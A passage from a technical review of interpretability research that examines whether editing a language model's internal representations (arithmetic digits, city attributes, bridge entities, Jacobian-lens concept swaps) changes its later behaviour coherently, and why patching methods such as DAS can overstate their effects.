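They also separated the 9 directions that determine the next digit from the other 13. For two numbers that share a first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping only the 13 directions should keep the first digit and change the second. The model kept the first digit with an average probability of 0.965 and changed the second as predicted 77.6 percent of the time. So an edit can affect a digit that the model hasn't started to write, which goes further than the single next move in the Othello experiments. But an edit at layer 43 changes a finished result, so it doesn't test whether the model would use the new number in another calculation.

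Asking for the same sum in a different format is like paraphrasing the question. Juan and colleagues gave Gemma the same sums as text and as images. A subspace learned from one format had only about 53 percent of its usual effect in the other, compared with about 77 percent when transferred between addition and subtraction within one format. Rotating and rescaling the change before applying it raised the effect across formats to 91 percent. Gemma therefore represents changes in number similarly in the two formats but along different directions, so an edit designed for text has to be adjusted before it is used on images.

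Carries are the hardest case. In 4251 + 3326 = 7577, no carry enters the tens column. If an edit makes the model continue as though one had, the answer should become 7587, with only the tens digit changed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used problems like this to test two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B, one from an early stage of post-training and the final one. Probes could detect the carries in both. But on 64 test pairs, DAS produced the complete predicted answer once in the earlier version and eight times in the final one. Whole-state patching at eight tokens never produced it.

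This is a much stricter criterion than Zhu and colleagues used, since any wrong digit counts as a failure. The low success rate also fits the weak results for carries on the MIB benchmark. Dalton can't tell whether the model represents carries in a more complicated form, whether the edits were in the wrong place, or whether the model doesn't use carries as the textbook method does. The model was also writing out its working, and in the final version, blocking attention to written statements about carries affected later predictions more than blocking random passages did. So text that still implies the old carry may work against the edit, much as the record of earlier moves works against an edit to an Othello board.

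The effect of an edit also depends on how well the model can do the calculation. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that patched 13 models by copying the activity of units involved in arithmetic from one version of a problem into another. The patch had the strongest effect on problems that the model answered correctly. Several of these studies measured success only on such problems, so their success rates may overstate how well an edit would work in general.

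In most of these experiments, the model gives only a short answer. They don't show whether it would use an edited sum consistently in a longer task, such as a budget, or stick to it when a user points out that 6 + 8 is 14.

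## Does changing an entity's representation carry its other facts along?

Changing a city's country has many consequences, whereas changing an 8 to a 9 in a sum mainly changes the total. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia and in another time zone, and most of its residents would probably speak Japanese. Researchers have judged edits to entities by two opposite standards. Under one, only the edited fact should change, while under the other, the facts that depend on it should change too.

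An early method, REMEDI, tried to write a new fact directly into a model's representation of an entity. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) introduced it in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*. They ran the model on a short description of the fact, took the resulting state, and trained a simple map to turn it into a vector that they could add to the state at the entity's name:

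edited entity = old entity + *W* × description + *b*

Researchers trained *W* and *b* so that the model's next words would fit the new fact. They could therefore describe an edit in ordinary language, without finding another entity that already had the attribute. But a vector that makes the model state a new fact may not change what follows from that fact, or may change unrelated facts, so researchers also needed a controlled way to measure an edit's other effects.

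### One attribute at a time

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The task is to find a part of the model's state that carries one attribute separately from the others.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain subspace carries the country. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and patch that subspace into questions about Paris, at the last token of the city's name. Two scores measure the result:

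- **Cause:** how often the model gives the source city's value for the edited attribute, which here is Japan.
- **Isolation:** how often it keeps the base city's value for another attribute, such as French or Europe, averaged over the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two. Many source prompts are ordinary Wikipedia sentences that don't call for any attribute, so the subspace can't succeed just by carrying an answer the model was about to give.

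Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally trains a subspace only to change the edited attribute. Huang and Wu's team added a second loss term that penalises changes to the other attributes. The table gives overall scores in percent for Llama2-7B, on entities and on prompt wordings absent from the training data.

| What the swap exchanges | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
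| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A DAS subspace also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50, because it would fail on cause and be perfect on isolation. Even the best method improved only moderately on that baseline.

All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. In the 32-layer model, isolation for the country subspace rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An edit to the country early in the network therefore tends to bring other facts about the source city with it, while an edit halfway through can be more selective.

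### Country, continent and language in newer models

Mueller and colleagues included three of the city attributes in the MIB benchmark. Half of the test questions are about the edited attribute, so the answer should change, and half are about another one, so the answer should stay the same. They kept only questions that the unedited models answered correctly, which were 70.5 percent of the questions for Gemma-2 2B and 66.5 percent for Llama-3.1 8B. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

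| Edited attribute | DAS, Gemma | DAS, Llama | Whole state, Gemma | Whole state, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (85) | 75 (83) | 48 (62) | 53 (62) |
| Language | 62 (70) | 63 (70) | 45 (56) | 47 (57) |
| Country | 57 (67) | 58 (64) | 49 (57) | 47 (53) |

Selected sparse autoencoder features reached at most 72 percent for the continent and 59 percent for the other two attributes.

An edit that did nothing would again score about 50, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Llama's best score for the country, 64 percent, could mean that the edit never disturbed another attribute but changed the country only 28 percent of the time, or that it always changed the country but left other attributes intact only 28 percent of the time. The continent scores are much better evidence, since a score of 83 percent requires at least 66 percent success on each half of the test.

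Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be found and separated, though the evidence is weaker in Llama. That conclusion seems too strong for the country attribute. Scores were also lower when the source was a Wikipedia sentence instead of a question about an attribute. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, swapping a city's language in Llama mostly failed when the two cities had different languages, which is another reason for caution.

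### Why isolation and coherence pull apart

Suppose an edit moves Paris to Japan and the model still places Paris in Europe. RAVEL counts both answers as successes, but no possible world makes both true. There are three different edits that a researcher might have in mind:

| Question about Paris | Change the country alone | Suppose that Paris is in Japan | Replace Paris with Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
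| Which country is it in? | Japan | Japan | Japan |
| Which continent is it on? | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| What language do people speak? | French | Probably Japanese | Japanese |
| What is its best-known tower? | The Eiffel Tower | The Eiffel Tower | Tokyo Tower |

The middle column is the coherent counterfactual. It is the hardest of the three to produce because the model has to combine a new fact with old ones and keep only the old ones that still hold. Replacing the whole entity doesn't require this, since the model has already learned the facts about Tokyo.

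RAVEL's overall score can't distinguish a perfect counterfactual edit from other outcomes. Such an edit scores 100 percent for cause, but 0 for isolation if changing the country also changes the continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Its overall score is then 50 percent, the same as for a perfect replacement of Paris with Tokyo and about the same as for no edit.

Huang and colleagues designed the benchmark this way to test whether a method can find one attribute among several that share the same units. A researcher who wants to know whether a subspace encodes the country has good reason to check that it doesn't also encode the language. But a method that isolates an attribute more successfully leaves the edited model less coherent. If a swap changes the country but not the continent, the model's answer about the continent evidently doesn't depend on that representation of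 the country.

Without the extra training for isolation, related facts often changed too. Intervening on the DAS subspace for any attribute of a city also affected the continent and the time zone. Intervening on the continent subspace, for instance, changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. Even the extra training couldn't separate some pairs of attributes. Huang and colleagues describe these pairs as having ripple effects, the term researchers use for the further changes an edited fact requires.

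That description overstates the result if it implies that the model reasons from one fact to the other. Latitude and longitude were among the hardest pairs to separate, yet knowing a city's latitude barely helps predict its longitude. A simpler explanation is that the subspace carried both values from the source city. Likewise, the model might answer "Asia" because the patch brought in Tokyo's continent along with its country.

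Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using a source city whose country suggests the wrong continent. Suppose they copy the country subspace from Vladivostok, a Russian city in Asia, into a question about Lima's continent. If the model answered "South America", that would mean the edit had no effect on the continent. An answer of "Asia" would suggest that the edit had copied Vladivostok's own continent. An answer of "Europe", the continent that texts most often associate with Russia, would suggest that the model had inferred the continent from the new country.

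### Changing an entity that the prompt never names

Researchers can also test whether later computation follows an edit by changing an intermediate entity that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model can reach the answer "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, so this is a two-hop question with Texas as the bridge entity.

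The researchers split the model's activity into interpretable features and found a group that represented Texas. They suppressed that group and switched on features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". It answered "Atlanta" when given features for Georgia, and "Victoria" when given features for the Canadian province of British Columbia, although places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger edit.

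The later layers had evidently used the new state to find a new capital. But the researchers found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas. Replacing Texas leaves that route in place, so the edit has to outweigh it. The researchers also tested only each state's capital, though a representation of California should be equally useful for finding its governor or largest city.

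### How the Jacobian lens finds a concept

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this broader kind of reuse in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This required a direction for each concept that didn't depend on any particular question, which they found using a method called the Jacobian lens.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the model's final state would change after a tiny change to one number in an earlier state. The researchers compute the lens for a layer ℓ as follows:

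1. Run the model on a passage of ordinary text and record its states.
2. Calculate how a small change to the layer-ℓ state at one position would affect the final state there and at every later position.
3. Average these derivatives over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix, *J*, for the layer.
4. Multiply *J* by the unembedding matrix *W*. Each row of the result is a direction for one token in the vocabulary.

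To read a state *h*, they apply the average effect and convert it into a ranking of tokens:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves the state unchanged. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, the team measured the effect on the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise.

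Averaging across many passages separates a concept from its use in one prompt. When the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening the representation of "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated passages, strengthening it should more consistently make the model likelier to write "spider", either immediately or later in the text.

There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the state, so the directions together can describe any state. The J-space is much smaller, containing only the states that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It is therefore a collection of many small regions rather than a subspace in the usual sense. The part of a state that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's states. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through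 the network, this part holds concepts the model is using. In earlier layers the lens finds mostly noise, and in the last few it mainly shows the token the model is about to output.

### Exchanging two coordinates

To replace France with China, the researchers put the directions for the two tokens side by side in a matrix *V* and work out how much of each the state contains:

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, which allows for any overlap between the directions. They then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state alone:

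*h*′ = *h* + *V*(swap(*c*) − *c*)

Take a made-up state with three units. Let the direction for France be (1, 0, 0) and the direction for China (0.6, 0.8, 0), and suppose the state is (4.3, 0.4, 3). It contains 4 of France, 0.5 of China and something else on the third unit:

4 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (4.3, 0.4, 3)

After the exchange, it contains 0.5 of France and 4 of China:

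0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (2.9, 3.2, 3)

The third unit keeps its value of 3. In a real model, the unchanged part is most of the state and may still contain a lot of information about France.

This method has an advantage over DAS as evidence because its directions can't have been fitted to the test questions. Gurnee and Sofroniew's team fixed them in advance, using general text rather than the right answers.

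### Swapping the middle step

For one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at every token position changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The effects extended beyond single facts. Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing the representation of "fight" with that of "light" before Claude wrote the second line changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed to suit the new one. When a prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", replacing the representations of the English words "big" and "bigger" with those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

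On 50 two-hop questions, replacing an entity's representation with that of a random alternative from the same category made the new entity's answer the model's top-ranked answer in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Weight edits often fail on two-hop questions.

A swap could succeed without any second step if the direction for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the middle entity with swapping the answer itself, at different depths. The middle-entity swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model used the entity before it had worked out the answer.

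They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. For each hidden entity, they averaged the states from varied prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the entities. They then split the result into a J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often each swap changed the model's top answer to the target answer across 90 questions.

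| What the swap exchanges | Success |
|---|---|
| The two token directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged representations | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that swapping the remainder works mainly because later layers use it to write the new entity into the J-space. Most of what the model represents about a hidden entity therefore seems to have little direct effect on these answers. The comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because the researchers chose its directions for their influence on the model's output, and the test measures output.

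### One swap, many questions

If a representation of France is available for general use, the same edit to it should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues used the same edit to replace the representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model gave China's answer to all three. RAVEL would count the change of continent against an edit meant to change only the capital.

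They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four entities, which gave 12 ordered pairs to swap. The model's first choice was the right answer for the new entity in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, or 53 percent.

Those totals don't show how many swaps worked on all of their questions. Each of the 48 swaps was tested on four questions, and 76 answers were correct, so at most 19 swaps can have produced four correct answers. At double strength, the limit is 25. The true numbers could be much lower if many swaps succeeded on only one or two questions. So a successful swap like the France example isn't typical.

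Success depended strongly on how much of the original concept the lens detected before the edit. Countries were the easiest to detect and swapped most reliably, while number words were the hardest to detect and swapped poorly. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that don't match those for single number words. The arithmetic experiments make the second explanation plausible, since other models represent numbers on a line and several circles, and one direction per number may capture that structure badly.

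The swap replaces France with another country whose facts the model already knows, so even a perfect score here would not show that the model can reason about a changed fact. The swap is closer to replacing Paris with Tokyo than to supposing that Paris is in Japan. If we wanted to move only the Eiffel Tower to Rome, swapping Paris for Rome everywhere wouldn't work, because the Louvre would move too.

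### Answers change while other behaviour stays the same

Swapping a representation can change a model's answers without changing all of its behaviour. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

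The researchers had applied the swap only to the tokens of the question, and the prompt was still full of Spanish words. Despite the apparent inconsistency, it was reasonable for the model to continue the text in Spanish, whatever it answered about that text.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The team used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length, so that the model had to track the number of characters to know where to end a line. They swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at all positions. For one passage, the model's answer about the length of a line changed from 46 to 65, and its answer about the first letter of that number changed from F to S. But when it continued the text, it still ended its lines in the same place.

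While the model was only continuing the text, the lens didn't detect a number. The model must have been tracking the length in some other form, perhaps like the curve that *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes. An edit can therefore change everything the model says about a fact while the model keeps acting on another representation of it. So questions alone aren't enough to test an edit, even if they are varied and the answers all agree.

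### Limits of the method and objections to the workspace account

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens covers only concepts with a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and a more abstract idea may not appear clearly. The lens also treats the contents of a state as an unordered list. If it detects "France" and "China", it doesn't show which country is the subject of the sentence and which is being compared with it. Editing one relation, such as where a tower stands, requires that kind of information. The researchers also can't make sense of some readings, and can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

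The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call the result a landmark but question how close the parallel is. Several of their objections also matter for editing. (The same collection includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.)

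Some of the swaps might have failed because they left related concepts in place. The J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts at a time, far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that many of these are facets of one idea, and later tests by Gurnee's team support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. If "France" usually comes with related tokens such as "French" and "Paris", a swap that exchanges only "France" and "China" leaves those other tokens unchanged.

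The commentary also points out that the brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. When the researchers tested one swap on many questions, they applied the edit at every token position across a band of layers. As in Othello, this prevents unedited positions from restoring the old value, but it also means the experiments don't show whether a change made in one place would spread to the rest of the model by itself.

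According to the theory, information should enter the workspace abruptly, but Dehaene and Naccache found no demonstration of this in the first draft. Gurnee's team then gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the model's state changed gradually as the blend shifted from one country to the other. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it switched sharply between them. An edit that is slightly too weak may therefore have almost no effect, which could be one reason doubling the strength of the swaps produced more correct answers.

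The neuroscientists also proposed a test in which a person has to avoid an obvious response. In the version for Claude, a passage hinted at France without naming it, and the model was told to name either France or a different country. Removing the direction for France from later layers made the model less likely to write "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to write "France" when told to name a different country. The same concept can have different effects in different layers, so an edit confined to a few layers may change one use of a fact and miss another.

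## When an intervention works, has it found what the model itself uses?

In all the experiments in the last four sections, researchers change part of a model's state, and if the answers change as predicted, they conclude that the model ordinarily uses that part to carry the variable they had in mind. But the edit may have worked in some other way. If the model carries the variable somewhere else, other answers that depend on it won't change, and the model's behaviour won't be coherent.

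### A pathway the network doesn't normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. The network takes in a number *x* and returns the same number:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first also holds *x* but is causally disconnected, meaning the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if changed. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

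| What the researcher patches | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The first unit | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The second unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| An equal mix of the first and second | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row shows a patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and do not differ in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The size of the patch comes from the difference in the first unit, but the output changes because the second unit changes. The network now returns 5, as it does when the researcher patches the third unit, even though patching the first or second unit alone has no effect on the output.

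The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in the circuit described earlier that names Mary as the recipient when John hands over a drink. The S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Mover heads use that signal from layer 9 onwards. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for this signal in the hidden units of layer 8's MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

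Swapping the signal should make the model name John instead of Mary. The table shows how much each patch reduced Mary's lead over John in the model's scores before softmax. When the reduction is above 100 percent, the model tends to prefer John.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in Mary's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction learned in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
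| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction learned in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying everything in the MLP slightly increased Mary's lead, but copying only one direction cut it by almost half. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state can't affect the rest of the model. When the team removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared, even though patching that part alone did nothing. For the residual stream direction, they removed the part that the Name Mover heads don't use to direct their attention, and this made little difference.

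They also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so that direction can't reflect anything the MLP had learned. In GPT2-XL, they found directions that changed the city the model gave for a landmark in the same way. They showed that for such a patch there is a rank-one weight edit, the kind that ROME makes, with nearly the same effect. A successful weight edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

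### Is a dormant pathway an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept that these effects occur but object to calling them illusions. Ordinary inputs vary along many dimensions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that a network does use can also have a disconnected part.

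By this test, the third unit in the small network would count as an illusion, even though it is the only unit the network uses. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do when they define a patch along a direction, the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one combination of hidden units affects the output, so both directions have the same connected part. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so two directions can have different connected parts for the test to compare.

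Wu and colleagues also question how large the effects were. A 46.7 percent cut in Mary's lead changed only 4.2 percent of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505, lowering it to 0.5025 halves the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argue that several components usually share such a task, so three with this effect would together change the answer. Both points are fair, and neither group disputes the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 4 percent of the answers in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream.

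Their criticism of the GPT2-XL experiment is stronger. The original team trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and there is no evidence that it would work for another landmark.

The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. The MLP might contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and patching one direction would then separate them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but think it is unlikely to be common, because their argument predicts such a direction in almost every MLP between two components that share a signal. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure".

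When testing coherence, what the edit leaves unchanged matters more than the label. After the mixed patch in the small network, the output is 5 but the third unit is still 1. A second output that depended on the third unit would still be based on the old number.

### A flexible enough map fits almost any network

DAS looks only for flat subspaces, and the arithmetic experiments gave some reason to think that models also represent variables along curves. It would be natural to let the method learn a curved, non-linear map instead. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on this map, causal abstraction becomes trivial. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes every interchange intervention succeed. The proof makes five assumptions:

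- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its layers to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because each input has its own state, a flexible map can in effect identify the exact prompt. The map can then convert the swapped variables into a state that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires, since each output has at least one state that produces it.

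In the earlier example of adding three numbers, the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 6 + 1 + 7. Replacing the base's sum of the first two numbers with the source's should give 7 + 4 = 11. An unrestricted map can do this calculation itself and send the combination of base and source to any state from which the network answers 11, even if the network never adds the first two numbers separately.

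The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the team also tried to learn one with a reversible neural network. On the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80 percent on networks with random weights. They then tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task with Mary and John. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet flexible maps aligned all four with the algorithm perfectly before the models had any training. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

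Linear maps were a better measure of what the model had learned than non-linear ones. The largest of the four models began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, whereas a linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This is the main empirical case for using only linear maps, a restriction that Sutter and colleagues find intuitively appealing but say they can't justify formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The team recommends using linear maps where there is reason to believe the variable is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

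A linear search could miss a variable that the model does use, such as a carry. Restricting the search this way also doesn't remove the dormant-pathway problem, because the direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear and one-dimensional.

Another of the team's experiments suggests a more direct safeguard, which is to test the map on new prompts. The flexible map failed when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. The subspaces that DAS found in an Alpaca model with random weights also failed on new prompts. A map that has memorised its training examples shouldn't transfer to new ones, so this test is at least as important as the choice between a linear and a non-linear map.

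### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In the table for GPT-2, intervening on the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than intervening on the entire stream, although the direction is only a small part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen and show that it results largely from the training objective.

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let *w* be the gradient, which gives how quickly the model's preference for the source's answer rises as each number in the state increases. For small changes, moving the state by a vector *v* changes this preference by *w* · *v*, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding. This is a first-order approximation because it ignores any curvature. Whole-state patching moves the state by Δ, so

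effect of the whole state = *w* · Δ

Patching along one direction *d* of length 1 moves the state by (*d* · Δ)*d*, so

effect of one direction = (*d* · Δ)(*w* · *d*)

Now divide the state completely into perpendicular directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. Their separate movements add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

*w* · Δ = (*d*₁ · Δ)(*w* · *d*₁) + (*d*₂ · Δ)(*w* · *d*₂) + …

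If the first direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the combined effect of the other directions must be negative, so together they push the output the opposite way.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the remainder contains opposing information. Suppose the state has two dimensions, Δ is (1, 0) and *w* is (1, 1). The prompts then differ only in the first dimension.

| What the researcher patches | Movement of the state | Effect |
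|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| The perpendicular direction (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The first direction moves the state by 0.35 in the second dimension, where the prompts don't differ. That movement, which the perpendicular direction would have cancelled, increases the effect. The direction (1, 0) isolates the variable perfectly but has an effect of only 1.

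The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between *w* and Δ. If the angle between them is θ and less than 90 degrees, then

largest effect ÷ effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees the formula gives 1.21, as in the table. In most of the models Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle the formula gives 3.3.

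The formula also applies to the three-unit network, where it is exact because the network is linear. Patching along the most effective direction would change the output from 1 to about 9.3, when it should reach only 5. Makelov's mixed direction gives exactly 5, the same as whole-state patching, so comparing effect sizes would reveal the problem with the first direction but not the second.

### Changing only the training objective

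DAS usually trains a direction with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer even after the edit has matched the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared-error loss, which penalises an edit for overshooting a target as well as for falling short. They tested both losses on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

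They started with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. Some direction could exceed that effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its effect was typically 1.64 to 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When they started from the same initial directions but used squared error with the whole-state effect as the target, the result was typically within 3 percent of that target.

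They also tested earlier places in the network, using six small models, and again found that DAS with cross-entropy usually had a larger effect than whole-state patching, at 16,489 of the 18,221 places where the prompts made a difference. At these earlier places, the excess depended on the training target. Training towards the effect of replacing the whole prompt still produced an excess, because a single place normally carries only part of that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the target was the effect of patching the whole state at the same place.

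In one example, the prompt gave a film review that said "I cherished it" and asked for a verdict. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had 9 percent of the effect of replacing the prompt, while copying only the DAS direction had 86 percent. When the researchers held later attention at its values from the unedited run, the DAS effect also fell to 9 percent. The direction had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to "cherished", which the natural state from the other review didn't do. Across all the places tested in the six models, holding attention fixed removed 58 percent of the DAS effect's excess over the whole-state effect, but only about 10 percent of the whole-state effect itself.

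DAS changed the output at 4,300 places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. The DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the prompt, but a map of where DAS succeeds would still mark these places as part of the model's method.

In a test on grammatical agreement, DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching when the prompts differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. On the last state before the output, the typical DAS effect was between 1.20 and 2.14 times that of patching the whole state. The researchers used these prompts to check whether whole-state patching was a poor reference because it copies other information that interferes with the variable.

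The objection holds on some benchmarks. On MIB's multiple-choice task, whole-state patching also copies the answer label, so at least part of DAS's lead there is real. An excess doesn't show that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had one, but Makelov and colleagues found that it lay close to the direction the Name Mover heads are most sensitive to. An effect of the right size doesn't show that a direction is right either, since many directions can have the same effect.

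### States that no prompt produces

Even if an edit uses the right variable, it can combine that variable with the rest of the state in a way the model has never encountered. In the disc example from the start, copying one coordinate between two natural states can produce a state outside the activation manifold, the region where natural states lie. Grant and colleagues prove that this eventually happens for almost any shape of region.

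In two dimensions, patching the first coordinate between every possible pair of natural states produces every combination of a natural first coordinate with a natural second coordinate. These combinations fill a rectangle whose sides line up with the coordinates. Some of the patched states must therefore lie outside the region of natural states, unless that region is already the same rectangle. In more dimensions, the only exceptions are the equivalent boxes.

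In a box of this kind, the two coordinates vary independently, but facts about the world are usually correlated. Most cities in Japan are Japanese-speaking and in Asia, so an edit that puts Paris in Japan but keeps its other properties will probably create an unusual state. The better a method is at changing one fact alone, the more often it will create such states. We can't reject every such edit, because counterfactuals often combine facts that don't occur together.

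Grant and colleagues therefore distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. A change is harmless if the later computation ignores it. If a later layer multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*, and *Wv* = 0, then adding *v* makes no difference to the result:

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* + *Wv* = *Wh*

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive. The team built a small network that shows this. It has three hidden units whose values can't go below zero. If the values add up to more than zero, the network assigns the input to class A. They edited two class B states by adding the average difference between the classes, as steering often does.

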